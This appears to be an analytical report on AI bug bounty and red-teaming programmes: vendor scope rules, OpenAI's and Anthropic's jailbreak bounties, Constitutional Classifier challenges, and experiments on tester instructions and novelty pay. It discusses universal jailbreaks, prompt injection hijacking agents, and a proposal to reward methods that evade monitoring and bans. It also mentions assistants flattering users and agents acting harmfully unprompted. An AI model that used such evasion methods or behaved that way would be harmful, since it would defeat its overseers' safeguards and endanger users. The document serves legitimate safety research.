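The numbers are small, and each policy counts equally, so a company with a billion users has the same weight as a start-up. Even so, the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. Vendors agree most about flaws that conventional software also has, such as one customer being able to read another's data. They are also keen to hear about model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model. Google said this was because models often contain sensitive intellectual property. That fits Ross Anderson's argument about who suffers when a system fails, because the vendor bears most of the loss from a stolen model.

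The row for harmful or insecure output is harder to interpret because it combines text that might hurt a reader with output that might damage a computer, such as unsafe code. Some of the ten policies that include it may cover only the second kind, so fewer than ten vendors may pay for reports of dangerous medical advice.

Scope also changes quickly. The earliest change that Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Asana, which makes project management software, accepted prompt injection in 2020. Only a few vendors made changes in the next two years, but seven did in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. Of the 205 changes in the study, 38% added or clarified something in scope or eligible, and 19% added or clarified exclusions. Some exclusions may be temporary, which is how Nubank, a digital bank, described its exclusion of applications based on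 language models.

The study covers only published policies, so it can't show what companies accept in private programmes or look for with their own red teams. A vendor that refuses reports of hallucinations may well employ people to measure them. The table describes only what outsiders can expect a reward for.

### Vendors' reasons for exclusion

Seven vendors excluded behaviour because they expected it. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as acceptable for a language model. This is reasonable if a report would only repeat what developers already know. They know that language models make things up, so another example of an invented citation teaches them very little. But a vendor may expect a behaviour because it designed the product that way or because it doesn't know how to prevent it, and users may be equally unprepared in both cases. For example, a patient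 may not expect an assistant to agree with a dangerous plan, even if the developer's engineers do.

The most common reason, which eight vendors gave, was that the flaw had no demonstrable impact. Google made the related point that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Without a rule like this, people would send in large numbers of screenshots of chatbots swearing. But impact is much easier to demonstrate for some harms than for others. A tester can show a changed password in a minute, but not a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. Google's argument also fails for some jailbreaks, because someone who obtains instructions for a weapon can use them to harm other people.

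Five vendors cited poor reproducibility. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single strange reply might be a fluke, and a company that can't reproduce a failure can't easily check whether a fix worked. But a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would still happen 1,000 times a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations. Reproducibility is therefore a poor measure of how many ordinary users will run into a flaw, though it is a sensible measure of how easily an attacker could exploit it on purpose.

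Two vendors argued that they couldn't patch the flaw. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues usually need "significant research and a broader approach". A bounty programme pays for reports that lead to repairs, so a company has some reason not to buy reports it can't act on. But vendors don't apply this argument consistently. Ten policies include prompt injection and only four exclude it, although nobody has a complete fix for that either. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks because it wants to improve the safeguards around its models, even though it can't make a model immune. A report can also be useful without a patch if it leads to a warning, better monitoring or new training data.

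Four more vendors excluded some flaws because they considered them low-risk. GitHub, for instance, accepts some risk in exchange for a product that is easier to use. Companies have to make such trade-offs, but outsiders can judge them only if the companies publish their reasoning. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors list their exclusions without explaining them.

The arguments from impact and reproducibility are the strongest, and both support conditions better than blanket exclusions. If invented facts are usually harmless, a programme can ask for evidence of harm and still accept the exceptions. Some vendors do this. Priceline, a travel company, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone could exploit in a meaningful way.

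### A worked case: OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

When Piao and colleagues collected their data, OpenAI was one of the eight vendors that accepted AI issues only through an unpaid channel. That changed in March 2026, when it announced a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that could lead to abuse or harm but don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The program runs alongside the older Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two.

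The rules list three areas. The first is agentic risk, or harm from products that act on a user's behalf, such as an AI browser. This includes connections made through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools. The second is OpenAI's proprietary information, including details about how its models reason. The third is the integrity of accounts and the platform, such as ways to evade a ban or get past controls on automated use.

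Applied to the seven failure classes, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Failure class | Treatment in the March 2026 rules |
| --- | --- |
| Security breaches | In scope, though unauthorised access belongs in the Security Bug Bounty |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns |
| Prompt injection | In scope if it reliably makes a victim's agent do harm or leak sensitive data |
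| False output | Not listed, so case by case at best |
| Bias | Not listed, so case by case at best |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Not listed, so case by case at best |
| Harmful actions no attacker prompted | In scope for agentic products, if the harm is plausible and material |

Under the last row, a tester can report any potentially harmful action by an agentic product, even one that nobody at OpenAI had anticipated. The rules cover much less of the harm that comes from conversation alone. For example, the listed categories would include an agent canceling a patient's prescription without being asked, but not a chatbot persuading the patient to stop taking the medicine.

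The chatbot's flaw might still qualify under the case-by-case clause, under which OpenAI may consider other flaws if they create a direct path to user harm and if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The pharmacist could make a good argument for the first condition, but a general tendency to agree with users has no discrete remedy. She might do better to report the flaw for one drug and propose a warning for conversations about it. The clause therefore gives testers a reason to describe narrow symptoms when the broad problem would be more useful to know about.

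With a 10% chance of acceptance and a $5,000 reward, the hypothetical search for flattery in the previous section would be worth $6.25 an hour instead of nothing. That is still far below the $22.50 for a data leak, but more than the $1.88 for the unreliable hijack.

Testers can't know whether 10% is the right figure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the standard as vague and recommends that AI labs publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with reasons. Publishing examples would cost little compared with raising rewards, and would help most with the classes the rules don't list, where testers have the least guidance.

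OpenAI handles jailbreaks separately, through private campaigns on particular harms that researchers have to apply to join. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which covered only that model, participants had to find a single jailbreak prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. A later campaign covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used five questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

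It makes sense to keep a search for biological weapons advice private and to admit only people with relevant experience. But the campaigns cover only a small part of what the public rules exclude. A jailbreak that produces convincing scripts for fraud would not count in either campaign. Its finder could submit it under the case-by-case clause, but a reward seems unlikely because the public rules exclude jailbreaks by name.

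### Whether fuller rules bring more reports

If vagueness deters testers, programmes with fuller rules should receive more valid reports. Laszka and colleagues tested a similar prediction with data from January 2016. The rules in their sample averaged 481 words, and the longest had 1,744. Programmes with longer rules generally fixed more bugs and thanked more hackers.

That comparison could be misleading because a large company probably has both longer rules and more bugs. Laszka and colleagues therefore ran regressions on 54 programmes. With no controls, each additional 100 words of rules was associated with about 18 more bugs fixed. Controlling for the average bounty, the programme's age and the popularity of the company's website reduced the figure to about 9, with weaker evidence for it. In the fullest model, which also included readability and the presence of particular clauses, the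 figure fell to about 1 and was no longer statistically significant.

Certain clauses were more reliably associated with the number of bugs fixed than length was. Programmes that explained when hackers could publish their findings fixed about 60 more bugs than similar programmes that didn't. A clause on duplicate reports was associated with about 47 more, and access to source code with about 46, although the evidence for these two was weaker. The clauses may reassure testers that the company will treat them fairly. But companies that write them are probably also better at answering reports and fixing bugs, and 54 data points are too few to rule out that explanation.

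The length of the rules is also a poor measure of their breadth, because a long list of exclusions makes them longer. We also can't tell from a count of fixed bugs whether the rules changed what people looked for. The study offers cautious support for clear terms on disclosure and duplicates, but no evidence about what would happen if an AI developer moved flattery or jailbreaks into scope.

### Instructions as a form of scope

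Testers without a bounty programme still get directions. For the content tester in China, a list of keywords served as the scope. Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions given in the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods they reviewed, where the organisers had published them.

They found thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ. Three concern the target: how narrowly the instructions name a risk, whether they define harm, and whether they give examples. The rest are length, the testers' expertise, the system under attack, rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method of judging results, the format of reports, limits on time or resources, whether people work simultaneously, and incentives.

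Scope rules and task instructions vary widely. In one exercise, Anthropic told crowdworkers that their goal was to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics. Other organisers named a single field, such as medicine, or listed and defined several categories of harm. The text given to automated attackers ranged from one line to more than 500 words.

Small practical rules can keep testers from finding whole classes of failure. In one exercise, Meta limited testers' messages to 30 words, which makes it hard to describe a complicated personal situation. Anthropic's crowdworkers were not supposed to cover several topics in one conversation. Feffer and colleagues also mention contests that gave no points to attacks that exceeded a set number of turns. Organisers may want such a limit to reward efficiency, but the pharmacist would score zero if her twenty exchanges exceeded it.

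Instructions tend to restrict the search differently for people and AI agents. People more often get a particular field to explore, which uses their expertise, and a list of things they must not do. Agents usually get a role to play and a general command to find harmful behaviour, often with an assurance that no ethical rules apply to them. An organisation that replaces its human testers with agents may therefore unintentionally change what it looks for.

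### An experiment on wording

To measure how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues gave the same AI attacker different versions of them. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model then rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

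For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin. Psychological harm narrowed to self-harm and then to one request about it. Harm to autonomy, which covered people's control over their decisions, identity and work, narrowed to copyright and then to reproducing a long passage from a novel.

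The attacker was GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open-weight model. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each of the 45 versions and improved them with PAIR, which revises a prompt based on the target's response. Five open-weight models served as targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 of these gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

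| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Broad instructions had the highest success rate overall, but the results varied by type of harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either narrower version. Specific instructions for physical harm probably led the attacker towards the requests that developers guard against most heavily. For psychological harm, the most specific version worked best.

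These results don't justify always using broad instructions. The experiment counts every success equally, but a working recipe for ricin is far more serious than most of what a broad search finds. It also tested only one progression from broad to specific instructions for each harm. Moving from autonomy to copyright changes the subject as well as the level of detail, so the results may reflect the topic of copyright more than the general effect of specificity.

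Instruction length had a strong statistical association with success. The success rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones, although short instructions did better than long ones after adjustment for other factors. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary length independently. The short and long instructions came mainly from different organisations, whose instructions also differ in many other ways.

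The same problem affects the results for examples and definitions. Instructions with examples of harmful behaviour had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without examples. Instructions that defined harm had a success rate of 15.1%, against 18.7% for those without a definition. An example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition might make it more likely to follow the rules it was trained to follow.

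Only two of the five original sets contained examples, though, and only two contained definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's set had both, so the difference between the 21.7% and the 15.1% comes from the differences between Anthropic's instructions and Meta's. Meta also told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep their messages short, which could have weakened the attacks for reasons unrelated to definitions. Finding out which explanation is right would require adding definitions to instructions that lack them and removing them from instructions that have them.

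The evidence on the choice of harm is stronger, because Feffer and colleagues assigned the harms themselves. A typical change in the named harm shifted the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the target model. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the chance to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. The comparison is rough because it depends on just three harms and five models. Still, it is a problem for anyone using success rates to decide which model is safer, because changing the instructions could make about as much difference as changing the model.

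These effects are modest. Specificity, length, examples and definitions together explain about 6% of the variation in outcomes in the statistical model. Adding the named harm, the original instructions and the target model raises this to about 10%. But the main patterns appeared again when a more capable proprietary model served as the attacker, and when it served as a target.

The experiment has two larger limits as evidence of what red teams look for. First, every attacker was an AI agent. Agents don't work for money, so this separates the effect of wording from the effect of pay, but people may respond to the same words differently. An experienced tester might ignore a definition that seems too narrow, or follow it closely because a manager will check. Second, a success rate doesn't measure coverage. An attacker that repeats one working trick a hundred times scores 100% despite finding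 only one failure, while one that finds ten different failures in a hundred attempts scores 10%.

The measure also gives whoever writes the instructions an incentive to tailor them to the result they want. Without falsifying anything, a testing company that wants to impress a client could choose broad wording and a kind of harm the model is only lightly guarded against, while a developer that wants a reassuring number could choose narrow wording and a heavily guarded harm. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions, or at least describe them on the thirteen dimensions when the exact text might help an attacker. Readers would then know what a low success rate refers to.

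### The case for narrow scope

One advantage of narrow rules is that they make results easier to compare. If fifty testers each look for whatever interests them, it is hard to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's. A fixed set of ten questions makes that much easier, provided the developer keeps the questions and the testing conditions the same. However, the result applies only to those questions.

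Limited review capacity is another reason for narrow scope rules. Earlier research that Laszka and colleagues cite found that between 35% and 55% of reports on bounty platforms were invalid, and that was before AI tools made reports so easy to write. Opening a programme to every false statement by a chatbot could bury the reports of stolen data. The extra reports would also need different reviewers. An engineer can confirm that a tester read someone else's files, but may not know whether advice about a blood thinner is dangerous.

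Clear limits can also protect testers legally, particularly when they come with a promise not to sue. A developer can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on somebody else's. OpenAI's rules on MCP, for instance, require testers to follow the terms of any outside service involved. An invitation to test anything might encourage people to do things the developer can't authorise.

These arguments are about what one programme can handle, so their force depends on whether someone else is looking for the excluded flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Google says that a vulnerability reward programme is the wrong format for content problems and directs people who find them to the reporting tools inside its products. This works reasonably well for problems that users notice, but less well for flattery, because a user who enjoys being agreed with has little reason to complain and outsiders can't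 expect to be paid for a systematic search.

Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting and by monitoring how people use their products, and share the data with outside researchers, but they stop short of recommending that vendors include these problems in their bounty programmes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* goes further and proposes rewards for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and isn't simply the user's mistake. For hallucinations, it suggests that labs start paying once their own tests no longer find new cases. Waiting until then would keep reviewers from being overwhelmed by reports of errors the developer already knows about, but outsiders would have no financial incentive to look for hallucinations while they are still common.

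## Bounty prices and the rules for a successful report

The highest price that AI bounty programmes offer for a flaw is more than a thousand times the lowest. OpenAI offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw, while 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, lists $100 for making a model reveal its hidden opening instructions. 0DIN's *Program Scope* covers models from more than a dozen developers, so it shows what a buyer will pay for flaws in other companies' products.

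Pogorelec reported OpenAI's security prices in November 2026. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the $7,500 limit for safety reports. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives the figure for Anthropic and also describes OpenAI's offer as it stood between April and July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reported Google's prices when its AI programme opened.

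| Failure class | Programme | What earns the reward | Top reward | Date of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security breach | OpenAI security | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| Security breach | OpenAI security | Other critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses | November 2026 |
| Security breach | Google AI | Leak of sensitive data | $15,000 | October 2025 |
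| Security breach | 0DIN | Extraction of a model's weights | $15,000 | June 2026 |
| Security breach | Google AI | Theft of a model | $5,000 | October 2025 |
| Jailbreak | OpenAI biology | One prompt that works on a fixed list of questions | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Jailbreak | Anthropic | One method that works on a fixed list of questions | $35,000 | Mid-2026 |
| Jailbreak | 0DIN | Getting past one model's safeguards | $500 to $1,000 | June 2026 |
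| Prompt injection or harmful agent action | Google AI | Change to a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 |
| Prompt injection or harmful agent action | OpenAI safety | Reliable, severe harm | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| False output, bias, flattery | All of these | | No listed price | |

The jailbreak prices differ so much partly because the buyers want different things. 0DIN pays for a method that gets restricted content out of one model, while OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a method that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions about biological weapons. 0DIN also declines some of the more common finds, including jailbreaks about illicit substances for every Claude entry it lists. It marks the $100 class as not applicable for every model, so nobody can currently earn that reward.

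Google's prices depend on the product as well as the flaw. An attack that changes a victim's data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product but $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. A tester who could find either would naturally start with the flagship. Model theft pays only $5,000, surprisingly little given that Google has described models as sensitive intellectual property. By Ross Anderson's argument about who bears the loss, the price should be higher, so that argument can't explain Google's price list on its own.

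In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws. For findings rated medium or above, the midpoint of the reward range more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. An exceptional security flaw can now earn about 23 times the announced maximum for a safety report. When Google raised its top prices in 2024, the share of reports in a middling category fell, and OpenAI's increase could similarly draw testers away from safety flaws. A new five-tier loyalty scheme adds to the incentive, because testers who stay with the security programme earn larger bonuses on later reports.

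### What the programmes have paid

Top rewards are a poor guide to what a typical report earns. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives payout figures for OpenAI's security programme from a few days after the safety programme opened. The security programme had rewarded 417 bugs, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months and a maximum of $100,000. A tester who used the maximum in the expected-pay formula would overestimate the average payout by a factor of about 170.

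At that point, the safety programme had made two awards, averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later reported six awards, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. The minimum payout was also $250, so if the displayed average was exact, every award in those months was the minimum.

The post dates the start of the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the launch on 25 March 2026. OpenAI described the March programme as public, so it may have run a private version first. The payouts fit that explanation fairly well. If OpenAI had made two awards averaging $500 after the launch, the three-month average would have stayed above $250 until late June. The public programme began in March 2026, so July 2025 is at most the date of a private trial.

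Six awards is a small number in either case. The post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI's staff can also move a report to the security programme, which would make the safety count look too low. The number of rejected reports would help to decide between these explanations, because many rejections would suggest that the rules are the reason, while few submissions would suggest a lack of interest.

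AI flaws account for a small part of Google's spending on bounties. Researchers had earned over $430,000 for reporting them by October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In 2024 alone, Google paid nearly $12 million across all its programmes, according to Expert Insights. Even if Google had paid the whole $430,000 that year, it would have been less than 4% of the total.

### Flaws that work less than half the time

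To earn a bounty, a report must also meet the programme's definition of success. OpenAI's announcement requires prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak a user's data to work in at least 50% of attempts, but it sets no percentage for other flaws. The detailed rules quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* are more lenient, allowing exploits that work only sometimes if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. Testers can't know in advance which standard a reviewer will apply, so a cautious tester will plan for 50%.

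Suppose a reviewer tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if at least five attempts succeed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts, so ten is only an example.

| How often the attack really works | Chance that the report passes |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 99% |

A tester who has found a hijack that works 30% of the time can improve it or look for something else. If the reward is $2,000, the report is now worth about $300. Ten more hours of work that raised the success rate to 60% would make it worth about $1,670, a gain of $137 an hour. The hypothetical search for a data leak earns only $22.50 an hour, so the tester will probably keep improving the same attack. The engineers then receive an attack they can easily reproduce, but they learn about one flaw instead of two.

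The 50% success threshold excludes some attacks that criminals would use, because they can profit from a much lower rate. Someone who sends a planted instruction to 10,000 people and succeeds 5% of the time hijacks 500 agents. Even against a single person, fourteen independent attempts at 5% each would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The Forum post calls the threshold far too high and suggests that a single case might be enough, since a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. A single-case rule would be hard to administer because a reviewer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in ten thousand. Paying for single cases would also attract many reports of flukes.

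A programme could instead lower the threshold as the possible harm rises, and ask the tester for a log of every attempt, including failed ones. OpenAI's softer wording already permits something like this. But most newcomers will read the announcement first, so changing its wording could bring in reports that the detailed rules would accept. Monitoring real use would still work better than a bounty for the rarest failures.

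### One method for a fixed list of questions

The threshold for a universal jailbreak is different because it covers a whole list of questions. In its ten-question campaign for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that worked on all ten, and $10,000 to the first team to get through the list with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and kept the top reward at $25,000. The company may give smaller awards for partial success.

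Each additional question makes the task harder. If a method has an 80% chance of working on any one question, and the questions are independent, it has a 33% chance of working on all five and an 11% chance of working on all ten. Real questions probably aren't independent, because a method that works on one will often work on similar ones. But a tester still has good reason to prefer a mediocre method that works on every question to an excellent one that fails on a single question.

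The list also limits what testers look for, since they gain nothing by asking about a pathogen or laboratory step that isn't on it. If a tester gets one extremely dangerous answer and no others, any payment is at the developer's discretion.

Developers have a reasonable argument for this rule. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who needs help with most of them would benefit more from a method that works every time than from one lucky answer. For that reason, Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the greatest risk. A fixed list also makes success easy to judge.

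### Anthropic's classifier programmes

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from this kind of bounty. Its programmes tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's replies and block material that could help with weapons. The filters learn from examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

The first test ran for two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. To succeed, a participant had to use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did.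 The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably made it harder to break.

Anthropic then improved the filters and opened a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, but after two days it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed the eighth level, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline. The other two used several individual jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

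Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. This was $25,000 more than it had promised, because it wanted to recognise the effort of the two who had not qualified for a prize. The 339 participants in its main count spent about 3,700 hours, so the average payment was roughly $15 an hour, but 335 of them received nothing.

The count of 339 also includes only people who passed at least one question, meaning they got an answer about chemical weapons that Anthropic's automated grader considered detailed enough to be harmful. Two of them passed seven questions and failed the eighth. If any of these answers would have really helped an attacker, it mattered more than the prize rules implied. But the questions were part of a test, and Anthropic hasn't claimed that any single answer would have been enough to make a weapon.

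The two programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of incentives. The second offered more money and produced a universal jailbreak, but it also used different filters and fewer questions, and participants learned immediately from its grader whether an answer counted. Anthropic acknowledges that this feedback made the challenge easier than a real attack, in which someone would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked.

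The first result was also weaker evidence of safety than 3,000 hours might suggest. If people find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, as they did in the public challenge, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is about 44%. This calculation unrealistically treats every hour as equally productive, but it shows how easily a group can miss a jailbreak that exists.

Anthropic has since raised the price. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in a short programme that ended on 18 May 2025, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The current $35,000 bounty may partly compensate testers for harder targets. At the success rate from the public challenge, it would be worth about $9.50 an hour to an average participant, and less if the safeguards have improved. It will mostly attract people who are much better than average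 or have other reasons to take part.

In early 2026, Anthropic reported on a new version that checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. By the same rough calculation, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours would be about 63% even if the new version were no stronger than the one in the public challenge. In a comparison during development, checking questions and answers together cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than half, which is better evidence of improvement. Reporting the high-risk vulnerability was also useful, because a rule that counted only universal jailbreaks would have left it out.

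### How to value a single dangerous answer

A severity scale offers one way to give credit for narrow but serious findings. Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and opened a HackerOne programme for reports of them in Claude Fable 5. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
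- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The total gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. For example, they can raise it if an output is severe enough to warrant a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. A finding that fails both a 50% threshold and a universal-jailbreak rule could therefore still receive a high rating.

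A jailbreak's score also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. A programme that paid by this scale would encourage testers to look for abilities that only the newest models have, instead of embarrassing answers that anyone could find with a search engine.

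The fourth question would create bad incentives if it affected pay. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. That makes sense for judging immediate danger, but a tester paid by the score could earn more by publishing the method before reporting it, and would have less reason to spend months on a difficult search. Anthropic's draft doesn't link the scale to payments, but a programme that did should leave this question out when setting bounties.

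### Paying for evasion that lasts

A bounty for one successful prompt also doesn't test most of a developer's other defences. In ordinary use, the developer can watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, ban them, and update the filters when someone finds a weakness. Anthropic did none of this in the February challenge because it wanted to test one fixed set of filters. OpenAI rewards ways to evade a ban through its safety programme and universal jailbreaks through its biology programme, but a real attacker might need to evade bans and keep a jailbreak working at the same time, for weeks.

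One proposal is to pay testers for getting past all the safeguards at once, for as long as they can. This would help estimate how many hours a skilled person needs to get each harmful answer with monitoring and bans switched on. Such an estimate would be useful in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It is a much better guide to how many attackers would give up than "no universal jailbreak found", which is hard to use in a safety case.

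Suppose a developer gives testers a long list of harmful tasks and pays $500 for each one completed over two months. Testers must use ordinary accounts, and the developer keeps monitoring and repairing the system. A tester whose clever jailbreak gets them banned on the second day might complete three tasks and earn $1,500, while one with a less clever method that goes unnoticed might complete forty and earn $20,000. Paying this way would shift effort from clever single prompts to methods that avoid detection and still work after repairs.

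It would also give testers a reason to keep their best method secret until the end, because reporting it would let the developer fix it. A criminal might find the same method before then. The developer could reduce this problem by paying a large bonus for early disclosure, or by recording every conversation and fixing the weaknesses it sees. The second option is closer to the conditions the test is supposed to measure, because the developer would do the same with a real attacker. Either way, the developer would need testers it trusts, since they would spend two months collecting dangerous answers.

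This approach would do little for failures that involve no attacker. When an assistant agrees with a patient's bad decision, the patient isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, so the hours needed to defeat them are the wrong measure of that risk.

### Two experiments on paying for novelty

Most bounty programmes already reward novelty crudely, since they pay only the first person to report a flaw. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tested a finer version that paid people more when their findings differed from earlier ones. They ran two preregistered experiments on the online panel Prolific, with 521 recruits in April 2025 and 554 in July. The results come from a September 2025 working draft that still has placeholders for several tables.

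The participants, who all lived in the United States, tried to get a chatbot to write harassing messages. The chatbot ran on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small, early open-weight model. Each person had three conversations and could write about anything. An automated service from OpenAI scored each reply for harassment from 0 to 1. To score novelty, the software turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the most similar earlier reply. If all the earlier replies were about politics, a reply about sport would score highly.

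The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two payment rules:

control pay = fixed payment + bonus × harassment

novelty pay = fixed payment + bonus × harassment × novelty

Only the second group saw the novelty scores. In the first experiment, novelty ran from 0 to 1, so these participants couldn't earn more than the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second experiment, it ran from 1 to 2, so they couldn't earn less. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 earned the control group 80% of the bonus. With a middling novelty score, the same reply earned the second group 40% in the first experiment and 120% in the second experiment.

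The researchers expected novelty pay to produce a higher average of harassment multiplied by novelty, but the control group did better in both experiments. The people paid for novelty got much less harassment out of the chatbot, and the best replies they got were only slightly more novel, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all replies, though, the novelty group scored higher on novelty in the second experiment. Their own messages were also slightly more varied in both experiments.

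Rehse and colleagues think that the participants struggled to pursue two goals at once, which is plausible because many of them found it hard to produce any harassment at all. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, so the people paid for novelty don't seem to have given up. But there is only modest evidence that paying for novelty makes overall results worse. The p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, were 0.025 and 0.037. They come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the registered prediction, and two-sided tests would roughly double them.

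Value for money also depended on the payment scale. Novelty pay produced more novel harassment per euro in the first experiment and less in the second. Part of that difference comes from the design, which made novelty pay cheaper than the control in April and more expensive in July. A smaller bonus might produce the same saving, so the results don't establish that novelty incentives save money.

The results looked better when the researchers counted only replies above a minimum harassment score. Among those, the novelty group's replies were consistently more novel, and at some cut-offs their combined score was also higher. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the payment rule also affected which replies passed the cut-off. Still, it suggests that a better rule would pay extra for novelty only when a finding is harmful enough to matter. A programme could also run two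 stages, with one reward for finding new areas and another for finding serious failures within them.

The novelty group moved towards different topics from the control group, but the chatbot's replies were no more varied overall. The researchers suggest that people may share ideas about what counts as unusual, so a crowd trying to be original can still make similar attempts. Testers can learn from a reply's score that they have moved away from earlier attempts, but not which areas nobody has explored. Organisers might do better to show testers a map of what others have tried.

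In both experiments, ordinary panel members spent about half an hour on one kind of harm. Experienced testers might cope better with two goals. Because only harassment earned a bonus, the design also can't show whether paying for novelty would move people from one class of failure to another, such as from jailbreaks to flattery.

### How programmes responded to AI-written reports

People who use AI to write reports can produce novel ones with little effort, and the large number of such reports in 2026 has changed several bounty programmes. Google has paused its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, until 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain and plans to announce a new format in the first quarter of 2027.

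In the meantime, Google has encouraged researchers to look for flaws under its other bounty programmes, including the AI programme, which was always separate. As a result, some capable testers may spend more time on AI products. People who send many bad reports may do the same, which would leave the AI programme's reviewers less time for difficult cases, such as an attack that works only occasionally.

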